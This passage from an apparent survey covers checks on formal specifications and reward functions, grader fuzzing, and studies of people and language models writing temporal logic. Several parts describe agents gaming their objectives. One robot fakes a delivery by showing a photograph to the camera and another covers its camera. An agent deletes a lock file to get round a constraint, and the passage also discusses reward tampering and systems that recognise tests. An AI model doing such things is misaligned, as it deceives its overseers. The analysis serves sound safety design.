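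They also test whether the strict reading of the implication changes the result. Suppose a system's output r has to show whether the input p has been on an odd number of times. The environment may turn q on only while r is on, and must turn q on at least once every two steps. A system could cheat by wrongly keeping r off for two steps, so that the environment can't meet both assumptions. The plain reading allows this, but the strict reading forbids it.

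If the engineer adds a requirement that makes the specification unrealizable under the strict reading, the specification should still be realizable under the plain reading, because the system can cheat. If it isn't, there is another error. For instance, she may have typed p instead of q in the assumption, making it require "q now or p at the next step". The environment can then always satisfy the assumption by keeping p on and q off, so the system can no longer cheat.

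A further check counts how many violations of the assumptions a system could tolerate. In the example, a robot that receives the signal "moveit" must eventually visit a marked area, and it must never hit an obstacle one cell away from that area. The specification assumes that the robot moves where its controller sends it, and that "moveit" comes only after the robot has signalled "ready". The engineer would expect the robot to tolerate one violation, but the tool reports five, because nothing requires the robot to signal "ready". It can therefore avoid ever receiving "moveit" and stay far from the obstacle. Adding the guarantee G F ready, which requires the robot to keep signalling "ready", reduces the number to one.

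Ehlers and Raman find the same omission by fixing one output permanently on or off and testing whether the specification is still realizable. Their specification is still realizable with "ready" permanently off. This check could also help with the warehouse robot that leaves its boxes behind. If the gripper is one of the robot's outputs, F target ∧ G ¬obstacle is realizable with the gripper permanently open, which might lead the engineer to notice that the specification doesn't require the robot to carry the boxes.

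Some of these checks require solving the synthesis game many times, so Ehlers and Raman suggest running them overnight. They acknowledge that their checks can't detect an engineer's misunderstanding of what the system is for.

### Playing against the synthesized system

An engineer can also play the role of the environment, choosing inputs and watching how the synthesized system responds. If she sent the alternating arbiter no requests, she would soon see it issue grants anyway. *Debugging Formal Specifications*, by Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, uses simulation this way to refine a specification until it matches the informal design intent.

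The engineer has to choose inputs that satisfy every assumption, because the system may behave arbitrarily once an assumption fails. She also has to track which goals the environment and the system have yet to meet. To make this easier, Ehlers and Raman's tool can generate a sample run in which the environment meets its assumptions, and label each step with the goals that the environment and the system are working toward.

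The engineer may also never try the input that exposes the error. In *Validating the Correctness of Reactive Systems Specifications Through Systematic Exploration*, Ma'ayan, Maoz and Rozi (2022) generate scenarios that systematically cover pairs of variable values. These scored 1.7 times as high as random scenarios at detecting planted errors. Student engineers using this method found errors they had missed, such as a car that drove in fog and one that crossed a junction on a red light.

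### A Lego forklift

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, wrote a specification for a physical robot. Their forklift had sensors for stations, obstacles and cargo, an emergency button, and motors for the wheels and the fork. They started from six requirements in plain English:

- Do not run into obstacles.
- Pick up and drop cargo only at stations.
- Do not try to lift cargo while already carrying some.
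- Keep delivering cargo.
- Never drop cargo at the station where it was picked up.
- Stop if someone presses the emergency button.

The first version had 7 assumptions and 12 guarantees, and the robot paused for two seconds after each cycle to finish its movements. The second version had 9 assumptions and 14 guarantees, and the robot ran without pauses. The tool built each controller in about two seconds, but the first controller had about 3,400 states and the second had about 2,900.

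An early specification assumed that the obstacle sensor would be clear one step after the robot turned. Maoz and Ringert inspected the controller and found nothing wrong, but the real robot turned and stopped in a corner of the room, where a 90-degree turn left it facing another wall. They considered a weaker assumption, that the sensor would *eventually* be clear after a turn. Under that assumption, the robot turned once and waited for the obstacle to disappear. The final version assumes that the sensor will clear only if the robot keeps turning or backing up until it does.

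In another early version, the robot sometimes stopped at a station and never moved again. The specification assumed that the station sensor's reading doesn't change while the robot is stopped, and that a robot driving forward eventually leaves the station. The robot made it impossible for both assumptions to hold by driving forward and then stopping forever. Maoz and Ringert found the cause because their tool labelled each of the controller's moves with a reason, such as preventing the environment from meeting an assumption. That controller had only 80 states, and later ones were too large to inspect by hand.

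Ehlers and Raman's check for breakable assumptions looks for this kind of error. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, also automated the search and added a way to find a minimal set of assumptions that causes the error. They found the problem was common among 79 specifications. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, detect the problem faster and synthesize controllers that never block an assumption, even when they could.

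The version without pauses had less reliable sensor readings. Once, the robot wrongly detected a station and stopped to drop its cargo. The next reading showed no station. This violated the assumption that the reading stays the same while the robot is stopped, and the robot never moved again. In another case, flickering readings violated the assumption that the robot meets at most two low obstacles between stations. The robot then drove forward forever without stopping for obstacles, although avoiding them was the first requirement on the list.

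Size was also a problem for unrealizable versions. One counterstrategy had 3,735 states, and the program the tool generated to explore it was too large to compile. Maoz and Ringert read the text output instead and found that the environment could acknowledge the same lift twice. *Spectra* (2019) describes later tools that summarize a counterstrategy in a much smaller form. Maoz and Ringert also wanted the robot to leave a station only with cargo, but this required an assumption they found too complicated to write in GR(1), so they weakened the guarantee.

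### Checking a reward function on paper

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 published papers on self-driving cars. One check compares two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way, such as a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give an example with a reward of 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash, so a car that crashes after four steps scores 3 and a parked car scores 0. Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine of the published reward functions, and seven scored the crash higher.

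Another check finds how much risk a reward function accepts. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and crashing scores −50. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 5/6. This reward function therefore prefers driving to staying parked even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimates, none of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, although one of them was for a racing game. The strictest would accept a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

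A realistic crash penalty might teach an inexperienced agent never to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, so that the final reward function still reflects the risk people accept.

Other checks test for guidance mixed in with the objective, which appeared in 13 of the 19 papers, and for outcomes that the reward function omits or counts twice. For example, separate penalties for collisions and repair costs count damage to the car twice. All of these checks require only reading and arithmetic, except the check for loopholes, which requires trained agents because it starts from observed bad behaviour.

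In practice, designers mostly rely on training to find mistakes. Knox describes a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts in which 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Trial and error can fit the reward function to one learning algorithm or task, and the best reward function in one setup may not be the best in another.

### Comparing a reward function with a true one

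Training an agent is also an unreliable test of a reward function, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the reward function looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. A good reward function can also look bad if the training algorithm fails.

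Gleave and colleagues instead measure the distance between two reward functions directly, using a method called EPIC. It first removes the effect of potential-based shaping, since this doesn't affect the best policy. For a move from state s to s′ by action a, the corrected reward is

R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM,

where m(s) is the average reward for leaving s by a random action to a random state, and M is the average of m over all states. Any potential-based bonus cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected reward functions over a chosen set of moves, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

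If one of the two reward functions is the true one, the distance limits how much true reward is lost by optimizing the other, even in a new environment. The chosen moves have to include those that the optimal policies make, and the limit is looser if those moves get little weight. With 100 states, 4 actions and equal weight on every move, the limit can be up to 40,000 times looser than if the weights perfectly matched the optimal policies' moves.

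Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal policies. Their distances give upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss between any two policies, but computing these distances requires the environment's transition probabilities.

Both methods need a true reward function for comparison, but a designer who had one wouldn't need another. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward functions produced by different learning methods, since those that agree are more likely to be right. But the learned functions may also agree because none of the training data included lava.

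### Comparing a reward function with a person's ranking

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) compares a reward function with a person's ranking of sample outcomes instead of with the true reward function. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient counts the pairs of outcomes that the person and the reward function rank the same way (P) and the pairs they rank in opposite ways (Q). If there are no ties, the score is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which runs from −1 to 1.

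In the driving example, the rewards are 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected reward of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The score counts every pair equally, however serious the disagreement. With 12 outcomes there are 66 pairs, and a reward function that reversed only the parked car and the gamble would score 0.97. A designer should therefore check which pairs are reversed as well as the score.

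In a study with 11 practitioners, they picked the better reward function 93% of the time with the metric and 65% without it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that the metric also helped practitioners tune a reward function's weights, though they still made 44 adjustments on average. The paper therefore turns the metric into a training objective, so that a program can learn the reward function from a person's preferences.

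### Fuzzing a grader before training

Engineers can test the automatic graders used to reward language models the same way they test other software. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) generates many kinds of wrong answers and gives each one to two graders, the one under test and a stricter one. If the grader under test accepts an answer that the stricter one rejects, an engineer should look at that answer before training begins.

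Ray's deliberately faulty graders accepted 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. These rates indicate how easily an agent could exploit such faults, but not how common the faults are in practice, because Ray planted them. Ray used a simple learning procedure that chose among answer templates, rather than training a language model. The procedure earned an average reward of 0.97 from the faulty maths grader, but the stricter grader accepted only 17% of its answers.

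The method can also locate the fault. The faulty maths grader accepted any answer that began with the right number, even if the final answer was wrong. Requiring a marked final answer reduced its errors from 100 to 28 out of 120, and a stricter numerical comparison removed the rest.

Ray also tested existing tools. The grader math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the correct number but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether math-verify was wrong to accept them depends on what the task required. Another tool, jsonschema, failed to parse any of 80 wrong tool calls, so the fact that it accepted none of them doesn't show that it can detect their mistakes.

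### What the tools can establish without running the agent

| Tool | What a person supplies for comparison | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ehlers and Raman's checks | Her expectations | Facts about every run the specification allows |
| Playing against the system | Her judgement of each response | How the system behaves in the runs she tries |
| Knox and colleagues' comparisons | A ranking that everyone accepts | Whether the reward function agrees on those outcomes |
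| EPIC and STARC | A true reward function | A limit on the loss from using the wrong one |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | A ranking of sample outcomes | How many pairs agree |
| Fuzzing | A stricter grader | Which generated answers the two graders treat differently |

Checks on specifications can rule out a fault completely. If there is no position from which a robot can force an assumption to fail, no controller can make it fail. But a reward function that ranks the crash below the parked car may still have a loophole elsewhere, and none of these reward tools computes what the best policy would do. This is partly because the specification tools have more information. Comparing the crash with the parked car requires no model of the environment, but with a model as complete as a synthesis tool's, a planning program could compute the best policy for a reward function.

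All of these tools compare the written objective with something a person supplies, so they miss any mistake that appears in both. If an engineer believes that the forklift is supposed to leave cargo in the corridor, her specification will match her expectations, and the tools won't find the mistake. Muslimani and colleagues warn that their metric can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Ray notes that the stricter grader is only a stand-in for correctness.

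A person can recognize a fault she never thought to write down. If the engineer with the courier robot ranked video clips of deliveries, she would see the trampled flowers and put that clip last. If she played against a synthesized courier, she would see only the signals in her specification, such as the robot's position and whether it has the parcel, and not the flowers. But she would notice the problem in the clips only if one showed a robot crossing the flower bed, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking a varied set of behaviours. They produced theirs by partially training agents on different reward functions.

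## Can people and language models write formulas more reliably than rewards?

People who recommend formulas often call them more intuitive than rewards. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested a version of this claim on people without AI expertise. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot and wrote an objective that would produce the behaviour they saw, once as a goal and once as a reward function. In the three tasks, a robot moved a suitcase around a workspace, an arm stacked blocks, and a self-driving car picked up a passenger and recharged its battery. Another fifteen participants read an objective and chose which of three videos matched it.

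A goal in this study was a list of facts that should be true at the end. In LTL it would be a single F followed by a conjunction, so participants could not write "always" or "until". The reward function was a grid with a score for each combination of fact and action, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. A program computed the best policy for each grid and compared it with the video.

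| Task | Responses per format | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 45 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Writing, with videos that marked facts becoming false | 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Writing, with scores for facts alone | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Predicting behaviour | 45 | 93.3% | 91.1% |

The large gap in the main study comes mostly from one mistake. Participants listed facts that were true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts it down at the end, which made the goal impossible. When new videos showed which facts became false, the gap disappeared. The scoring also favoured rewards slightly. It counted a reward as correct if it allowed the right behaviour along with others, as four of the 45 responses did, but counted a goal as wrong if it left out a necessary fact.

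Participants still preferred goals. About 87% of those writing objectives found goals easier, and they rated the workload at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards. They also took about 80% longer to write rewards. But they weren't reliably more accurate with the format they preferred.

Rani and colleagues expected people to leave things out, but found that people more often put in too much. This is weak evidence about how often requirements are forgotten in practice, because each task had only six or seven facts and the screen listed all of them, whereas an engineer writing a real specification has no such list.

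The suitcase mistake suggests that people describe a task as a series of events. Temporal logic can express such a series directly, as in F(holding ∧ F delivered), but an end-state goal can't. Temporal logic might therefore suit people better than the goals in this study, if they can write it correctly.

### Writing and reading temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying this after a roboticist introducing LTL at a research talk made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They tested 57 students in an applied logic course, 29 researchers with some experience of LTL and, later, 11 other students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights.

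When participants translated English into LTL, both groups of students got 47% of their answers wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. They made fewer errors translating LTL into English, with error rates of 23% and 24% for the two student groups and 15% for the researchers. An engineer setting an objective has to write the formula, which is the harder task.

Several people misread this formula:

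G(Red → (X ¬Red ∧ X X Red))

They said it means that the red light blinks forever. Checking it step by step gives a different answer:

1. If the light is on at step 5, it must be off at step 6 and on at step 7.
2. Since it is on at step 7, it must be off at step 8 and on at step 9, and so on. Once the light comes on, it does blink forever.
3. Nothing requires the light to come on in the first place. If it never does, the left side of the implication is false at every step and the formula is true.

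A panel with a dead red bulb therefore satisfies the formula. This is the same problem as the request that never comes, but here the reader makes the mistake before any tool has run. Adding the clause Red ∨ X Red would require the light to blink from the start.

When writing formulas, participants often mistakenly left out G. They also made mistakes with "the red light is on in exactly one state", which two formal-methods researchers and fifteen students wrote as something like F(Red ∧ X G ¬Red). This formula requires the light to go off for good at some point, but allows it to flash any number of times before that. The correct version is ¬Red U (Red ∧ X G ¬Red), which has the same form as the formula for the car that visits the petrol station once.

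In both examples, the formula allows more than the person thought it did. *Right or Wrong* (2024) found the same tendency when novices wrote properties of software models. About 7% of their submissions in simpler logics were too permissive, compared with about 15% in logics with quantifiers or temporal operators. A formula that is too permissive is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because a system can satisfy it and still violate the person's intent.

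### Judging whether a formula guarantees success

The guarantee from a stricter formula is useful only if someone can tell that the formula implies the intent. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested almost exactly this judgement in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. They used formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time windows and numerical measurements to the operators of LTL.

The 62 participants looked at positions in a grid version of capture the flag, where the blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding stationary red players. For each position, they read a formula and decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win for blue. They could answer that the formula was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan satisfied it and lost. Each person judged 30 cases.

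Mean accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give about 33%. But half of the formulas were valid, so answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, more than the average participant scored.

Participants approved formulas more often than they rejected them, whether the formulas were valid or allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although the task asked whether every plan the formula allowed would win.

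The symbols don't seem to be the main obstacle. Presenting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree, as was done in some cases, made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. The 13 people who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat higher. They were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

These results contradict the common assumption that people can interpret temporal-logic specifications. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone except their own authors.

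In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve performance by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants played a similar game but could answer only valid or invalid, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the formula before calling it valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, a program also rejected routes that broke the formula.

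| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant. Each group had only 13 to 15 people after excluding those who gave up, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of a few points, but it does show that drawing isn't an easy way to fix people's errors.

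One losing route is enough to prove that a formula is invalid, but three winning routes don't show whether some other route loses. Among people who drew without feedback, those who wrongly approved an invalid formula were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to follow it but hadn't looked for a losing route. One participant described imagining a robot that was trying to get caught, which is close to how a counterstrategy works.

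Neither study gave anyone a reward function to check. The low scores on formulas are a reason to doubt that formulas are easy to read, but they don't show that reward functions are easier to read.

### Experts writing rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how well reinforcement learning experts write rewards. The study used a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

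The researchers first ran experiments without people. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger. They then changed a setting, such as the discount factor, and ranked the functions again. One function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 training episodes, its agents spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99.

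The full rankings barely agreed. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, rankings under different discount factors had correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Some disagreement is expected, because changing the discount factor also changes which policy is optimal. But the learning rate affects only how the agent learns, and rankings under two learning rates had a correlation of just 0.11. Each setting had only ten training runs, so noise probably lowered these correlations too.

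Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 expert-written reward functions, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward function, agents spent about 232,000 steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 steps under another. A designer who tunes a reward by watching one algorithm learn may therefore be fitting it to that algorithm, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

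They then gave 30 experts an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same game. All the experts had used or studied reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. Their reward functions had to work wherever the food and water were.

When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions made the right behaviour optimal, but only 47% did when the food and water were as far apart as possible. The other 53% failed to specify the task, even though writing a reward function for this game meant choosing only four numbers. Twenty-two experts tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried another that did much better than their submission under at least one standard algorithm.

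The experts didn't need to take these risks. Giving 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise states the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of them added guidance anyway, usually by asking how good each state was. One expert reasoned that the worst state was hungry and thirsty, the best was neither, and being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. The resulting scores were:

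| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this ranking is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. For a rough calculation, suppose the food is nine steps from the water. Walking there without becoming thirsty earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points. The agent can then eat for about ten steps before thirst returns, earning about 10 points. Walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9 points. The whole trip takes 28 steps and earns about 4 points, while drinking for 28 steps earns up to 8.4.

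The expert had ranked states one at a time, but the agent adds up scores over a whole run. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts ranked states this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Readers of formulas made a related mistake when they looked at one winning plan instead of all of them. Both groups judged examples and missed what the objective implied across everything the agent could do.

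### Professional engineers

Comparing the researchers' 28% error rate in writing LTL with the 53% of experts whose rewards failed doesn't show that formulas are safer, because the tasks were too different. Greenman and colleagues' participants translated one English sentence at a time, about lights that already had names. Booth and colleagues' experts had to design an objective for a whole game that would work in every layout. A plain LTL formula can't even express "as many steps as possible without hunger".

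Professionals have more time than these participants had, and they have colleagues and software. Greenman and colleagues gave people no solver, and an engineer who used one to generate sample traces of the blinking-light formula might notice the dark panel. But Greenman and colleagues warn that a tool can't help if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way. Someone training an agent would also notice if it never ate. But if the food and water were close together during training, they might not notice a faulty reward until the layout changed.

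The capture-the-flag studies have a different limitation. "Blue wins" is easy to define, so a program could have checked the formulas instead of an engineer checking them by eye. Hurley and colleagues chose a simple intent so that they could mark the answers. They argue that if people struggle with this, they are likely to do worse with intents that nobody can write down precisely, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. That is plausible, but an engineer who has worked with cyclists for years knows far more about them than a volunteer knows about an unfamiliar game. Siu and colleagues suggest that training in auditing, where people practise finding ways to break rules, might help more than training in logic.

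No participants in these experiments wrote both a temporal formula and a reward for the same task. The closest comparison is by Rani and colleagues, who used simple goals, predictable environments and a few dozen people, and found no reliable advantage for either format.

### Letting a language model write the formula

If people find formulas hard to write, they could describe what they want in ordinary language and let a language model translate it into a formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested this on 15 requirements from real software documents. Six models translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first try 83% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 63% for GPT 5-mini, the weakest model.

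*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) reports the translation accuracy of newer models. A program counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula, even if it was written differently.

| Sentences to translate | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 678 errands for a robot, such as visiting one place and avoiding another | 91.0% | 88.5% |
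| 1,992 sentences about 249 complicated formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% |

The second row comes from a benchmark by Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated random formulas and turned them into English with templates, so the sentences don't much resemble an engineer's requests. The rover commands are more natural, but they all combine patterns from a fixed list of eleven. Small models that can run on a robot did much worse without special training, and none of the 20 that Schön and colleagues tried scored above 58% on any of the three sets.

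Even 97% accuracy is less reassuring for a whole specification, because every part has to be right. The final specification for Maoz and Ringert's Lego forklift had 23 assumptions and guarantees. If a model translated each correctly with probability 0.97, and its errors were independent, the specification would be right about half the time. At 83%, it would be right about 1% of the time.

The models' mistakes resemble the ones people make. In 23 of the formulas that Newcomb and Ochoa rejected, the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement. The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two emission-control conditions. Write e and h for these conditions, a for automatic mode and p for "override permitted". GPT 5-mini gave:

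G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

This requires the system to permit an override when neither condition holds. If e is true, the left side is false, so the formula allows an override that the requirement forbids. A clause such as G((e ∨ h) → ¬p) is missing. Only 17% of first attempts at this requirement were correct, and four of the six models never got it right in five tries. The models also did badly on a rule that only the person who started a call may talk while everyone else may only listen. Many of the formulas covered the speaker or the listeners, but not both.

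*RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows similar errors in a smaller model trained on this task. The model translated "remains less than 0.3" with F instead of G, so a single moment below 0.3 would satisfy the formula. In another case, it omitted the condition that a car is in reverse gear, so the car would brake for any obstacle behind it even when driving forward.

Fang and colleagues try to fix this by training the translator with a reward function that combines four scores, for using the right variables, resembling the original sentence, having about the right length, and resembling the reference formula as text. The wrong F would lower most of these scores very little, because the formula has the right variables, the right length and all but one of the right characters. They report better translations than earlier methods produced, but their reward is a proxy for meaning, so a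 formula could score well and still mean the wrong thing.

Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers judge correctness. *LTLGuard* (2026) notes that an earlier evaluation accepted only the expert's reading of an ambiguous requirement, so a model could lose marks for an equally reasonable one. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) studies translation into a logic that, unlike LTL, can express what a group of agents is able to bring about. Automatic equivalence checking doesn't work well for this logic, so another language model judges whether a translation keeps the intended meaning.

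A user with no reference formula has to judge the translation herself. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest asking the model to explain each formula in plain language and using a program that draws it as a timeline. Both may help, but participants in Siu and colleagues' study were no better at judging formulas in English than in symbols, and they tended to approve the formulas they were shown.

An accurate translation also omits whatever the original sentence omits. If the engineer with the courier robot types "deliver the parcel", F delivered is a perfect translation. A model that inferred she cared about the flowers and added G ¬flower_bed would serve her better, but its formula would fail a test of equivalence to F delivered.

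## What follows for giving objectives to capable agents?

Suppose the engineer with the courier robot remembers the flowers and writes F delivered ∧ G ¬flower_bed. The logic defines how "delivered" and "flower_bed" combine, but not when either is true. Something outside the formula has to determine that from camera images, position readings or a customer's tap on a phone, and a capable robot may be able to influence those inputs. The formula also lacks the description of the garden that a proof would need, and it doesn't limit the resources the robot may use to make success more certain.

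### From sensor readings to true and false

A labelling function decides which of a formula's basic terms, or propositions, are true at each step. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, write it as

L: S × A × S → 2^AP

The labelling function takes the state before a step, the action and the state after, and returns the set of propositions that hold. For the courier, it returns {delivered} for a step that ends with the parcel on the doormat and the empty set for a step along the path. The automaton for the formula reads only these sets, so a program can evaluate the formula correctly and still be wrong about whether the parcel was delivered.

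*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) notes that much of the literature assumes the agent can observe the propositions, either perfectly or with some noise. *Do It for HER* (2026) objects that researchers usually treat the labelling function as a black box, which invites errors and makes the formulas harder to interpret. For example, a reader can understand every symbol in G ¬flower_bed without knowing whether a fallen petal on the path counts as a flower bed.

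Even an accurate sensor is often wrong about rare events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office with 108 grid cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. The sensor fires in 99% of cells with a machine and stays silent in 99% of cells without one. When it fires, the probability that a machine is really there is

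(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

About one detection in three is false, because cells without a machine are so much more common.

Li and colleagues compared several ways for an agent to track its progress through a reward machine when labels are uncertain. The simplest method rounds each label to true or false. In one test, the agent had to drive along a road with a traffic light that it couldn't see when reversing. The light was red less than half the time, so rounding set the label for running a red light to false, and the agent often reversed through the intersection.

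A second method keeps the probabilities but treats each reading as new evidence. It failed when a robot had to make sure three kitchen chores were done before leaving the house. Each chore had a one-third chance of being done at the start, and the robot couldn't see the kitchen from the foyer. The method counted every step in the foyer as another one-in-three chance that a chore was done, so the estimated probability for each chore rose as 1 − (2/3)ᵗ and passed 98% after ten steps. The robot wandered outside the kitchen and left the chores undone.

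A third method trains a model to estimate progress from the whole history, which lets it learn that repeated observations of the same thing aren't independent. An agent using this method did about as well as one given the true labels, but the method needs training data for the specific task. All of these agents received the true reward during training, so they gained nothing by misjudging the labels.

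Parac and colleagues go further and learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their agents reliably learned to visit four locations in order when detections were 90% likely to be correct. At 80%, performance began to slip with four locations and dropped sharply with five. At that accuracy, five detections in a row are all correct only about a third of the time. An earlier method that assumes perfect labels solved the four-location task without noise but never converged when the labels were noisy.

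In a test with several noisy sensors, agents given a correct specification, in the form of a hand-written reward machine, did worse than agents that had learned their own. The belief that the task was complete grew a little with each step, which could end a run early. Parac and colleagues also assume that the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a human supervisor judges it, but this is the hardest label to get for many real tasks.

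### Labels that the agent can change

These methods treat wrong labels as accidental. An error rate measured on ordinary runs is much less informative if the agent can choose which runs occur.

Suppose a doorstep camera determines whether "delivered" is true, and it recognises 98% of real deliveries. The robot's best route gets the parcel there on time 95% of the time, so a real attempt produces the label with probability 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93. If holding a photograph of a parcel up to the camera produces the label with probability 0.99, an agent that maximises the chance of satisfying F delivered, according to the labels, will use the photograph. The parcel never leaves the van, so the goal is met only in the labels, whereas the robot that parked in the obstacle's corner really did make an assumption false.

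*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same problem for rewards. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and describes design principles that together keep either from being useful to the agent as a means to its goal. An agent given a formula could also tamper in both ways, by overwriting the stored formula or by falsifying the labels, as with the photograph.

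Prohibitions can be even easier to fake. If "no flowers detected" counts as "not in the flower bed", a robot can satisfy G ¬flower_bed by covering its camera. The engineer can instead require positive evidence, such as G paving_visible. Covering the camera then violates the formula, but so does mud on the lens. A picture of paving taped over the lens would still satisfy it.

The shared build cache raises the same problem for software agents. The missing clause was G ¬delete_in_use. Suppose a file counts as in use while a lock file sits beside it, and any team can remove the lock. An agent could then satisfy the clause by deleting the lock before the cache file. The remedy is to store the lock where the agent has no write permission, which requires changing the computer system rather than the formula.

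Another remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by what it predicts will happen to the parcel, rather than by the label it expects to receive. A plan to hold up a photograph then fails, because it doesn't put a parcel on the doormat. For this to work, the agent's model must treat "the parcel is on the doormat" and "the camera reports a parcel" as separate facts and be right about both.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

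Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make a model of this kind part of a general proposal for AI safety. It has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

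The certificate may be a complete proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. World models range from opaque simulators learned from data, to causal models audited by experts, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The paper argues that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in highly capable systems, because testers may miss a failure and a deceptive system might recognise the test.

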